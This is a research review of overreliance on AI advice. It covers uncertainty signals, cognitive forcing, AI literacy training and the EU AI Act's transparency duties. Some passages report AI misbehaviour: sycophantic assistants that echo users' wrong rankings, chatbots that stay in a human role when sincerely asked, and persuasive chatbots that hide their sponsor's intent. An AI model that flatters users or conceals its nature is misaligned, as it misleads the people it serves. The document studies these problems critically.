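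A signal can also mark the wrong places. Bo and colleagues tested highlighting that marked uncertain words, and it did not significantly improve accuracy. Such highlighting can flag a choice between two synonyms and leave a false claim unmarked. Ibrahim and colleagues note that uncertainty is harder to calculate reliably for language models than for older systems that predicted a single category.

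In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used the AI's verdict in 62.6% of cases when it reported more than 50% certainty, and in 46.5% when it reported less. The verdicts with high certainty were no more likely to be right than the others, so following the percentage could not improve anyone's decisions. Each claim always appeared with the same percentage, so part of the difference may come from the claims themselves.

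A more promising approach is to match how confident the whole explanation sounds to how likely the answer is to be right. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which explanations matched to a model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between how confident users were in its answers and how often those answers were right. This makes users' beliefs more accurate, which should improve their decisions if they act on those beliefs. The method depends on the model's internal confidence being a good guide to its accuracy.

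Ibrahim and colleagues describe systems that explain only the leading answer when the AI is confident, and explain the alternatives too when it isn't. A doctor using such a system would see the case for a second diagnosis when it was most likely to matter, without reading about unlikely diagnoses every time.

### Cognitive forcing

Explanations and expressions of doubt help only people who pay attention to them. Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think by changing when or how they receive the AI's advice. The best-known test is in *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who analysed data from 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

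The researchers tested three forms of cognitive forcing:

- People saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- People made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said the AI was processing the image.

They compared these designs with two that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of the two also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. Some participants worked without AI. The table shows averages for each type of design because designs within a type did not differ significantly.

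| Outcome | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Best replacement made as well, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But people who never saw the AI's suggestion still did much better on those questions. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when they saw the suggestions immediately.

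Overall accuracy barely changed, so cognitive forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% in those cases. Like other measures that increase caution, cognitive forcing is therefore best suited to decisions where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, or where the AI is often wrong.

One explanation for the benefit is that people gain less by skipping the check. Normally, accepting a suggestion at once saves time and effort. A 30-second wait removes most of the time saved. People who have to choose first have already done some of the work they would otherwise avoid, and they have their own answer to compare with the AI's.

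The implicit answers that Bo and colleagues tested with GPT-4o also made people miss helpful advice more often in the estimation task, so the trade-off is not limited to pictures of food or simulated AI.

People found the forcing designs more complex than immediate suggestions. They also liked and trusted them slightly less. These differences were not significant in the whole sample, but they were among people with a high need for cognition, the trait of enjoying demanding thinking. In this half of the sample, agreement with "I would like to use this system frequently" fell from 3.75 to 3.44 on a five-point scale. In the other half, it didn't change significantly.

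The people who disliked forcing may also have benefited most from it. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among people with a high need for cognition and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't, and suggest stricter designs for the second group.

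The evidence for such a gap is weak. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people with a high need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the others. Both gains were significant and similar in size. The groups differed more clearly on the complete task, which also required picking the best replacement, but few in either group completed it when the AI was wrong (11% and 6% with forcing). A company could reasonably try the same forcing design on all its users before building separate versions for different personalities.

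## Teaching people about AI

Training could achieve more than a notice or a warning, because people can apply what they learn to any chatbot. The AI Act accordingly includes a duty to support staff's AI literacy. But short lessons have changed people's knowledge and intentions more clearly than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A two-hour workshop with practice had more promising results, though in a study with weaker controls. Longer courses for doctors remain largely untested, because the trials included no untrained doctors for comparison.

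### A four-minute text

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a lesson that any school could hand out. In October 2024, final-year school students in Estonia read about ChatGPT and then worked on eight maths puzzles with its help. The puzzles came from a competition for pupils four or five years younger. For each puzzle, students saw a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer and decided whether to use it. Half of these answers were wrong. Students who declined an answer chose from four others.

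The experimental text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, showed examples of its errors and gave tips for using it. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading the text. The control group read only a general introduction to ChatGPT, which took about a minute.

| | Full text | General introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 19 | 17 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
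| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Discrimination gap | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

Overall, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. Those who had read the full text accepted about 7 percentage points fewer than the control group, but this difference was not significant. They also rejected about 18 points more of the right answers, which was a significant difference (p = 0.025). If anything, the text made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

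The experiment had only 36 students, too few to establish the claim in its title. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in wrong answers accepted that runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The increase in right answers rejected could be anywhere from about 2 to 33 points. The researchers also excluded five students for reading the experimental text in under 30 seconds, but mention no similar exclusions from the control group. Removing careless readers from only one group probably made the text look more useful than it was.

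Puppart and Aru find the extra rejections hard to explain. They cite Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes avoided its advice even when it was right. They doubt that the students reacted this way, because they would then have accepted fewer wrong answers too. But students did accept slightly fewer, and the confidence interval includes a fall as large as 18 points. The text may therefore have made students warier of every answer.

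It may also have contained little that was new to them. Students who read it said they had learned more than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations. They also didn't take longer to decide whether to use an answer, with both groups averaging about 1.6 minutes.

Even students who rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT often failed to find the right one. Of the 69 times they rejected a wrong answer, they then chose the right one 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options. Doubting an AI's answer helps only if people can work out the right one or look it up.

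### Other short lessons

Two earlier experiments that Puppart and Aru cite were more successful. A five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel reduced both overreliance and underreliance. A short text by Chiang and Yin reduced overreliance by warning people that an AI performs worse on kinds of data it was not trained on. Descriptions of where a system fails, such as this warning, help people choose which answers to doubt. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

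Teaching can also increase reliance. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, the published plan for a study of programmers, describes an experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read instructions about AI delegated decisions to an AI 14.1 percentage points more often. The AI improved performance on average, so delegating more was probably sensible. If success had been measured by a drop in reliance, this result would have counted as a failure.

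Simply urging people to be sceptical seems to help less. TRR 318, a research centre on explainable AI, reports that Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

Lessons about how AI works are also supposed to correct over-attribution. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested this with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long:

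- The "machines" video explained the mechanism by which language models generate text.
- The "tools" video described the tasks they are suited to.
- The "companions" video presented them as potential social partners with intentions of their own.

Participants then rated how far language models have 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. People who had watched the "companions" video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The "machines" video did not significantly lower the ratings compared with no video. This fairly direct test did not support Weizenbaum's hope that explaining a program would dispel the illusion of a mind. However, the researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized differences, so they may have missed a smaller effect of the explanation.

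A second experiment with 604 people produced the same pattern of beliefs and also tested reliance. People who had watched the "machines" video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Explaining how AI works may therefore make people more alert even if it doesn't change their beliefs about machine minds. But readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, and most of the wrong answers that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested contained no contradictions.

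### Intentions to ask ChatGPT about health

A lesson can also teach people when not to ask a chatbot. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested this in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, analysing data from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. Participants then said how likely they were to ask ChatGPT in various health situations.

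In higher-risk situations, average intention to ask ChatGPT was 3.12 out of 5 in the control group, 2.69 among people who saw the images and 2.42 among those who watched the animation. All three pairwise differences were significant. In lower-risk situations, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.80). The lesson therefore seems to have made people more selective about using ChatGPT rather than more reluctant in general.

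However, the trial measured only intentions. Someone who has just watched an animation advising caution may give the cautious answer in a survey and still ask ChatGPT about chest pain later. The effect on health also depends on what people do instead of asking ChatGPT. Asking a doctor may be safer, but searching a forum or ignoring the symptom may not be. Participants also did not judge any of ChatGPT's answers, so the trial does not show whether the lesson helped them recognise a wrong one.

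### A two-hour workshop

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson, with practice, at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong, and discussed common problems in the models' answers. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt (the text a user types to a model). They predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

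Two days later, these pupils and a group that had not attended the workshop worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. The pupils did not know that half the prompts left out important information and were likely to produce poor answers.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
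| Complete prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score on the science problems | 11.4 out of 20 | 10.3 out of 20 |

The clearest difference was that, after a poor first prompt, pupils from the workshop asked about twice as many follow-up questions. They also accepted fewer incomplete prompts, but not significantly fewer complete ones. Their scores were slightly higher (p = 0.04), but they were not significantly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones (d′ = 0.53 compared with 0.28, p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop may have done more to help pupils act on problems they had noticed than to help them notice problems.

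The workshop also seems to have made it less risky for pupils to write their own prompts. In the control group, pupils who replaced a complete prompt usually got a worse result than when they kept one, probably because they left out something important. Replacing a complete prompt did not worsen results for pupils who took the workshop. A lesson that tells pupils to question the AI without teaching them what a good prompt contains could therefore backfire.

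These results look much better than the Estonian ones, but the two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Content | How ChatGPT works, its errors, tips for use | How language models work and fail, how to prompt them and judge answers |
| Practice | None | Group exercises with a chatbot |
| Length | About 4 minutes | 2 hours |
| Main outcome | Accepting right and wrong answers | Accepting prompts and asking follow-up questions |
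| Assignment | Individual students, at random | Whole classes, by timetable |
| Control group | Read a general introduction | No lesson |
| Time of test | Straight after reading | Two days later |

The difference may be due to practice, the extra time or the easier outcome. Asking a follow-up question takes a few seconds and doesn't require knowing the right answer, while finding the error in a maths argument can be as hard as solving the problem. The workshop was also not meant to teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, so the study provides little evidence about errors like the invented cases that misled the lawyers.

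The French study's controls are weaker too. The researchers could not randomly assign individual pupils, so one group may have been better at science from the start. Their main analysis accounted for each pupil solving several problems, but not for pupils sharing classes and teachers, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less motivated than their classmates, their absence improved the workshop group's results. The control group had no alternative lesson, so part of the benefit may have come from the workshop pupils receiving attention or guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

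Clerc and colleagues also found that neither pupils' views on AI nor their ratings of their own thinking habits predicted their scores on the science problems (correlations of 0.01 and 0.04). The questionnaire on AI had not been validated for this age group, but the result is a reason for caution about courses that measure their success by questionnaire. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model during its training reported higher AI literacy than a control group, averaging 55.2 points compared with 51.4. The difference is fairly large, at more than half a standard deviation, but it doesn't establish that they would handle a wrong answer from an AI better.

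### Asking in a way that gets better answers

Lessons on prompting can help by improving the AI's advice, even if people become no better at judging it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Sixty participants ranked items in survival puzzles on their own, then consulted an AI assistant before making a final decision. People whose first rankings were worse also received worse advice, because the assistant tended to repeat their ideas instead of correcting them.

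Participants did this before and after a lesson on prompting, either in general or with a focus on sycophancy. The training reduced how often the assistant copied people's wrong rankings and significantly improved its advice, but errors still passed from the user to the assistant and back. The training helped by changing how people asked, so developers could also provide this benefit by making the model less likely to agree with users. That would protect people who never take a course, including those whose first ideas are worst.

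### Doctors with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Most workplaces give employees less AI training than this. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wanted, diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o.

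The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive unaltered advice. For the others, they planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Three assessors, who did not know which group a doctor was in, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
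| Cases with the right leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. The doctors could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

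The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken the course. If untrained doctors would have lost 30 points instead of 14, the course was very useful. If they would also have lost 14, it was useless against this kind of error. If they would have lost fewer, it did harm by making doctors more comfortable with the tool.

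To find out, researchers would need a larger trial that randomly assigns doctors to training or no training, then gives both groups both kinds of advice. Judging by the confidence interval for the reasoning score, adding 44 untrained doctors would reliably reveal a benefit only if training prevented nearly half of the harm that wrong advice does to untrained doctors. Detecting a one-third reduction in that harm would require about 240 doctors in total.

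A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also enrolled only trained doctors, 60 in all. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025) appears to be the registered plan for it. The plan compares doctors who have access to ChatGPT-4o with doctors who don't, after at least ten hours of training for everyone. This design can show whether ChatGPT helps trained doctors, but a hospital deciding whether to pay for the training needs a comparison of trained and untrained doctors.

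### People who already know more about AI

Many studies compare how much people already know about AI with how they behave, and the results conflict. Puppart and Aru cite work by Horowitz and Kahn in which people who knew more about AI tended to show less overreliance and less under-reliance. They also describe a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments with an AI's help. Clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it.

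However, a study led by Aalto University in Finland found that people with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance with ChatGPT less accurately. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. They scored 3 points higher than a comparison population without AI but overestimated their own scores by 4 points. A second study with 452 people had similar results.

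This finding is about how people judged their own performance, so it doesn't show that AI-literate people accepted more of the AI's errors. But someone who overestimates their results has less reason to check them. Most participants sent ChatGPT only one prompt per problem and accepted the answer. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* suggests that people are also poor at judging whether AI has helped them. Of 185 medical students, 65 diagnosed more accurately after using AI and 26 less accurately. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change, so a high rating did not indicate whether the AI had helped or hurt.

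The study of programmers is the most detailed. Its plan, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, called for recruiting at least 550 Americans who could program and measuring their AI literacy with a questionnaire. Participants would write code for three small tasks, see code for the same tasks from the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, and then revise their own. For a randomly chosen group, the assistant's code for the second task would contain invented variables. Such an assistant can easily make this mistake because it has to produce column names without access to the data file.

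Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) report in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* that people with higher AI literacy took less of the assistant's advice. The difference was largest when the advice was bad, but it also appeared when the advice was good. In signal detection terms, these people seem both better at telling good advice from bad and more inclined to reject advice in general. Whether this helps them depends on how often the assistant is right.

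None of these studies can show what a course would achieve, because the researchers did not assign people to learn about AI. An experienced programmer probably knows more about language models and is also better at spotting bad code, so programming skill could explain the whole association. The planned analysis for the programming study adjusts for skill, but a few questions and three short tasks measure skill imperfectly. The analysis also adjusts for trust in AI, which would hide part of the effect of knowledge if knowledge protects people by lowering their trust.

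Causation may also run the other way, because someone who has lost a day's work to a chatbot's mistake has a reason to read about how chatbots fail. When questionnaires ask people to rate their own knowledge, those who overrate their AI skills may also overrate their score on a logic test. That would produce the pattern in the Aalto study even if knowing about AI had no effect on confidence. Even where knowledge does improve judgment, people may have acquired it over years of use, so an afternoon's course might not reproduce it.

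### Practice with an AI's mistakes

A course can tell people that an AI makes mistakes or let them experience the mistakes. Experience has an advantage because someone who has just accepted a wrong answer and then seen the right one can't easily believe that only other people get fooled. In the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, people were much better at telling a reliable assistant from an unreliable one when they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

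However, that experiment taught people about one particular assistant, and they may not apply the lesson to a different one. It also compared feedback with no feedback, rather than with telling people about mistakes in advance. The French workshop combined explanation with practice, so it doesn't show the effect of either one alone. To compare the two, researchers could give one group a lecture on an AI's typical errors, have another group encounter the same errors in an exercise with feedback, and then test both groups on new answers.

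Teachers already have some models for such exercises. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) proposes that people learn when to rely on an AI system by searching for its faults. Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, study how computing students respond to AI-written code that contains deliberate bugs. Dietvorst and colleagues found evidence that seeing an algorithm err can put people off its good advice, so anyone who uses these exercises should also test whether students still accept correct output. Mixing errors with correct answers in roughly the proportion that users will meet at work should reduce this risk.

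Practicing with an AI that is always right may be dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

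| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No group saw errors from the start, so the experiment can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed. But many product demonstrations and introductory courses also begin with examples in which everything works.

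The radiologists' results also suggest that knowing the subject protects people more than a course on AI might. The most experienced readers lost about 37 points when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 60 for the least experienced. The researchers did not assign experience, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, a radiologist who can read the image can check the AI's suggestion against their own reading. The Estonian students often had no such check when they rejected a wrong answer and then picked another wrong one.

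### How long the effects last

An employer who trains staff once a year needs the effects to last for months. Puppart and Aru tested students immediately after they read the text, and Clerc and colleagues tested pupils after two days. Chen and colleagues ran their second experiment nine months after the first, but they showed participants the videos during the second. They found that the videos still had similar effects after AI and public attitudes had changed, but they didn't test whether the effects of one viewing last nine months.

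Research on media literacy, which teaches people to recognise false or misleading news, has a similar gap. In *Rhyme or reason*, Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin write that little is known about the longer-term effects of traditional lessons, which are often complex and time-consuming. They designed a simpler lesson that people could easily remember and carry out, and ran an experiment with two rounds of measurement to study whether the effects of both kinds last.

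The same design would suit AI training. Researchers would test people on a mix of right and wrong answers soon after a course and again some months later, with new answers each time. A comparison group would take an unrelated course and the same tests. Researchers would need to recruit extra people because some would drop out. The French study lost 27 of its workshop pupils in two days.

Students should eventually drop some of what a course teaches them about AI, because AI systems change. The Estonian students learned about ChatGPT's weaknesses in 2024, when it failed puzzles written for 13- and 14-year-olds. Newer models solve far harder problems, so a student who still rejects a chatbot's answers to such puzzles because of that lesson would now mostly be rejecting correct ones. Habits such as looking up a cited source go out of date more slowly than lists of tasks that AI can't do, so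 courses that include such lists need regular updates.

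## What the EU AI Act requires and how the evidence bears on it

The AI Act addresses misplaced trust mainly by making companies inform people. Article 50 requires notices and labels, Article 4 requires companies to support staff training, and Article 14 requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on them. The evidence supports using notices to prevent mistaken identity, but it gives little reason to expect them to reduce overreliance or manipulation, although the European Commission lists both as goals.

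### The four duties in Article 50

The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. A shop that builds a support chatbot and runs it under its own name is a provider, while an advertising agency that makes pictures with another company's image generator is a deployer.

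Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current wording of Article 50, which contains these duties:

| Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are interacting with AI | The fact is obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Mark the output so that software can detect that AI made or altered it | Help with standard editing; output that does not substantially alter the user's material |
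| Deployers of systems that infer emotions or sort people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to the system that it is operating | None beyond crime fighting |
| Deployers of systems that produce deepfakes, or text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | For text, human review or editorial control, if someone also holds editorial responsibility |

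All four duties also have exceptions for fighting crime. Police may run an undercover chatbot if the law authorises it, but people who use a chatbot to report crimes must be told that it is one. Deepfakes in evidently artistic or satirical works must still be disclosed, but only in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

People must receive the information clearly, and no later than their first interaction with the system or first exposure to the content. The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, but it did not delay the identity notice.

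The most detailed explanation of these duties is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under them, for example, a deepfake made before 2 August needs no label, but an AI-written article on a matter of public interest does if it was still unpublished on that date.

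A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million a fine of up to €60,000.

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products follow the rules, share enforcement of the Act with the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. So the AI Office would normally check ChatGPT's notice, while a national authority would check the notice on a furniture shop's chatbot running on an OpenAI model. Anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain.

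### The code of practice

Companies that generate or publish AI content can use the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted the code, which appeared on 10 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* says that deployers who sign commit to clearly and visibly disclosing deepfakes and AI text on matters of public interest. The code also covers machine-readable marks but not the identity notice, so chatbot providers must work out how to comply with that requirement from the Act and the guidelines.

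The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Authorities will focus on whether signatories have carried out the code's measures. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and can expect more requests for information. Authorities may also reduce a fine for a company that followed the code.

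However, signing a code does not conclusively prove compliance. The preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so authorities do not have to assume that a signatory complies unless they can show otherwise. Compliance also does not show that a label is effective, because an authority can confirm that the label is present, legible and detectable without learning whether it helps readers tell true claims from false ones.

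### What counts as an identity notice

Providers can choose the form of the notice, but the European Commission lists several that are not enough by themselves:

- a statement in the terms and conditions, a web address or technical documentation
- a watermark or metadata that users cannot perceive
- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like character that may mislead
- a general line such as "Services on this website use AI"
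- a purely technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"

A support chatbot that signs itself "Anna, your assistant" would therefore need a plainer statement that it is an AI. This part of the guidelines fits the evidence well, because a notice can't stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a human if they don't see or understand the notice.

In its guidelines, the Commission expects one prominent notice before a person's first interaction to be enough in most cases. It also says that people should receive the information at least once at the start of an interactive session. For someone who uses a chatbot every day, these statements could mean one notice in total or one every day, so it is safer for a provider to show a notice at the start of each session.

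The Commission also warns that too many notices can cause "banner blindness", its term for habituation. But it considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier contexts, including health and financial advice, AI companions, and conversations with children or people in distress. It doesn't specify how often they should appear, and its guidelines cite no trial of such reminders. Some researchers fear that reminders from AI companions could increase users' attachment or distress.

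A patient who asks a chatbot whether two medicines can be taken together may already know that it is a machine, so reminding them of this would not help them notice a wrong answer. A warning to check that combination with a pharmacist would be more useful, but Article 50 does not require one.

A chatbot must also identify itself as AI when someone asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about it. *Disclosure By Design* (2026), which appeared before the guidelines, proposes disclosure on request as a general rule for conversational AI. Users could then check whenever they had doubts, without constant notices interrupting a role-play they had chosen. The rule needs testing because a chatbot told to play a human character might stay in character when a user sincerely asks. The researchers therefore built an evaluation that measures how often text and voice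 systems disclose that they are AI under ordinary, role-playing and adversarial instructions. A regulator could use the same method to check compliance.

The guidelines go furthest for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel or negotiating a contract. An agent should disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* points out that the guidelines cover agents capable of interacting with people, whereas the Act covers systems "intended" to do so. The duty to name the person behind the agent is also hard to find in Article 50(1), which mentions only interaction with an AI system. A court might therefore not uphold either extension.

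### When it is obvious that the system is AI

A provider can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are interacting with AI. This standard comes from EU consumer law. According to the European Commission, a provider must consider everyone likely to use the system, including people outside its target audience, and ask what an average member of that group would notice. The exception applies only if there is "almost no doubt left". A system open to the general public doesn't qualify if its users include children or other vulnerable people for whom it is less obvious that they are interacting with AI.

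This strict reading means that many people will be notified of something they already know. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98–99% of participants recognised the chatbot as AI even without a notice. But the average effect in such a group reveals little about how a notice affects people who would otherwise be mistaken, because only about 5 to 10 of the 509 participants who saw no notice were mistaken. If 1% of a service's 10 million users were mistaken, that would be 100,000 people. A short notice is only a small inconvenience to the other users, so the Commission's strictness is reasonable even if the notice has no measurable effect on the average user.

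The Commission's examples of cases where it is obvious that a person is using AI include systems intended only for "properly trained health professionals" to support diagnosis and suggest treatments. Exempting these systems from the identity notice is sensible, because a radiologist who opens a diagnostic program knows that the answers come from a machine. But the exemption depends only on whether doctors know they are using AI, and they can know this and still misjudge its advice. Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning when some of ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

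The exemption therefore doesn't show that trained staff are safe from overreliance. The guidelines also don't specify whether "properly trained" refers to medicine, AI or both. For another exempt case, an assistant for a company's own employees, they explicitly require staff to be AI literate. If doctors must also be AI literate, their exemption depends on training whose effect on their judgment hasn't been tested.

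### Impersonation

Notices are best at preventing people from mistaking AI for a human. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, most readers realised that AI had written a message only when a label told them. A label can correct a mistaken belief about who wrote a text even if it doesn't change how persuasive the text is.

The main limit of the disclosure requirement is that the people most likely to exploit such mistakes are the least likely to comply. A criminal who clones a relative's voice to ask for money will not disclose that the voice is fake. Article 50 can still make impersonation harder, because it requires the voice generator's supplier to mark its output. But the person answering the phone cannot hear a machine-readable mark, so it protects them only if the phone or network detects it and warns them.

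Well-implemented notices could even make some frauds more convincing. If every legitimate company's chatbot identifies itself as AI, people may assume that a caller who doesn't is human. Unlabelled images gained credibility in a similar way in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, but nobody seems to have tested whether the same happens in conversations.

### Overreliance

The European Commission writes that the identity notice should also help people make informed decisions about a system's output, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. It attributes these purposes to recital 132 in the Act's preamble, but the risks mentioned there, as quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 132*, are "impersonation or deception". The Commission's aim for the notice is therefore more ambitious than the recital's.

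An identity notice is poorly suited to calibrating trust because it carries no information about accuracy. Suppose one chatbot answers 60% of tax questions correctly and another 99%. Both must display the same notice, so it gives users no reason to trust the second more than the first. It could only raise or lower their trust in AI in general. To calibrate their trust, users would need to know the system's accuracy on tax questions or, better still, see evidence for the particular answer.

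The main experiments on identity notices measured attitudes, purchases or cooperation, not whether people accepted wrong answers, so they don't directly test whether the notices serve this purpose. The closest evidence comes from error warnings, which at least mention that the AI can make mistakes. Those warnings sometimes helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the benefits were small or fragile. An identity notice contains less information, so it is unlikely to work better.

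Whether a notice calibrates trust also depends on what people expect of AI. It will reduce trust among people who think machines are unreliable, but may increase it among those who think machines are objective, as the paper on the Chinese labelling experiment suggested. A regulator could test the Commission's claim by showing people right and wrong answers, with and without the notice, and comparing how often they accept each.

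### Manipulation

The European Commission also names manipulation at scale among the risks that Article 50 should reduce, and the evidence on this risk is more direct. An identity notice had no practical effect on a political chatbot's influence, while disclosing the chatbot's intent roughly halved that influence. Article 50 requires the identity notice but not the disclosure of intent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would keep the current duty and add intent disclosure.

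However, their experiment doesn't rule out every benefit of the identity notice, because participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot before they could continue. Outside the experiment, someone who learns that a campaign's messages come from a machine can close the window. If the notice makes people leave, it could reduce the campaign's total influence without making the people who stay any harder to persuade. A field experiment that offered the same conversation with and without a notice could measure how many people left.

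Other EU rules cover parts of this gap. Consumer law forbids companies from misleading customers about the main characteristics of a product or service. The rules on political advertising require sponsors to identify themselves but, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, do not govern AI chatbots. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain manipulative or deceptive AI systems, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that argues truthfully for a rent law while hiding its sponsor's instructions might fall outside all three.

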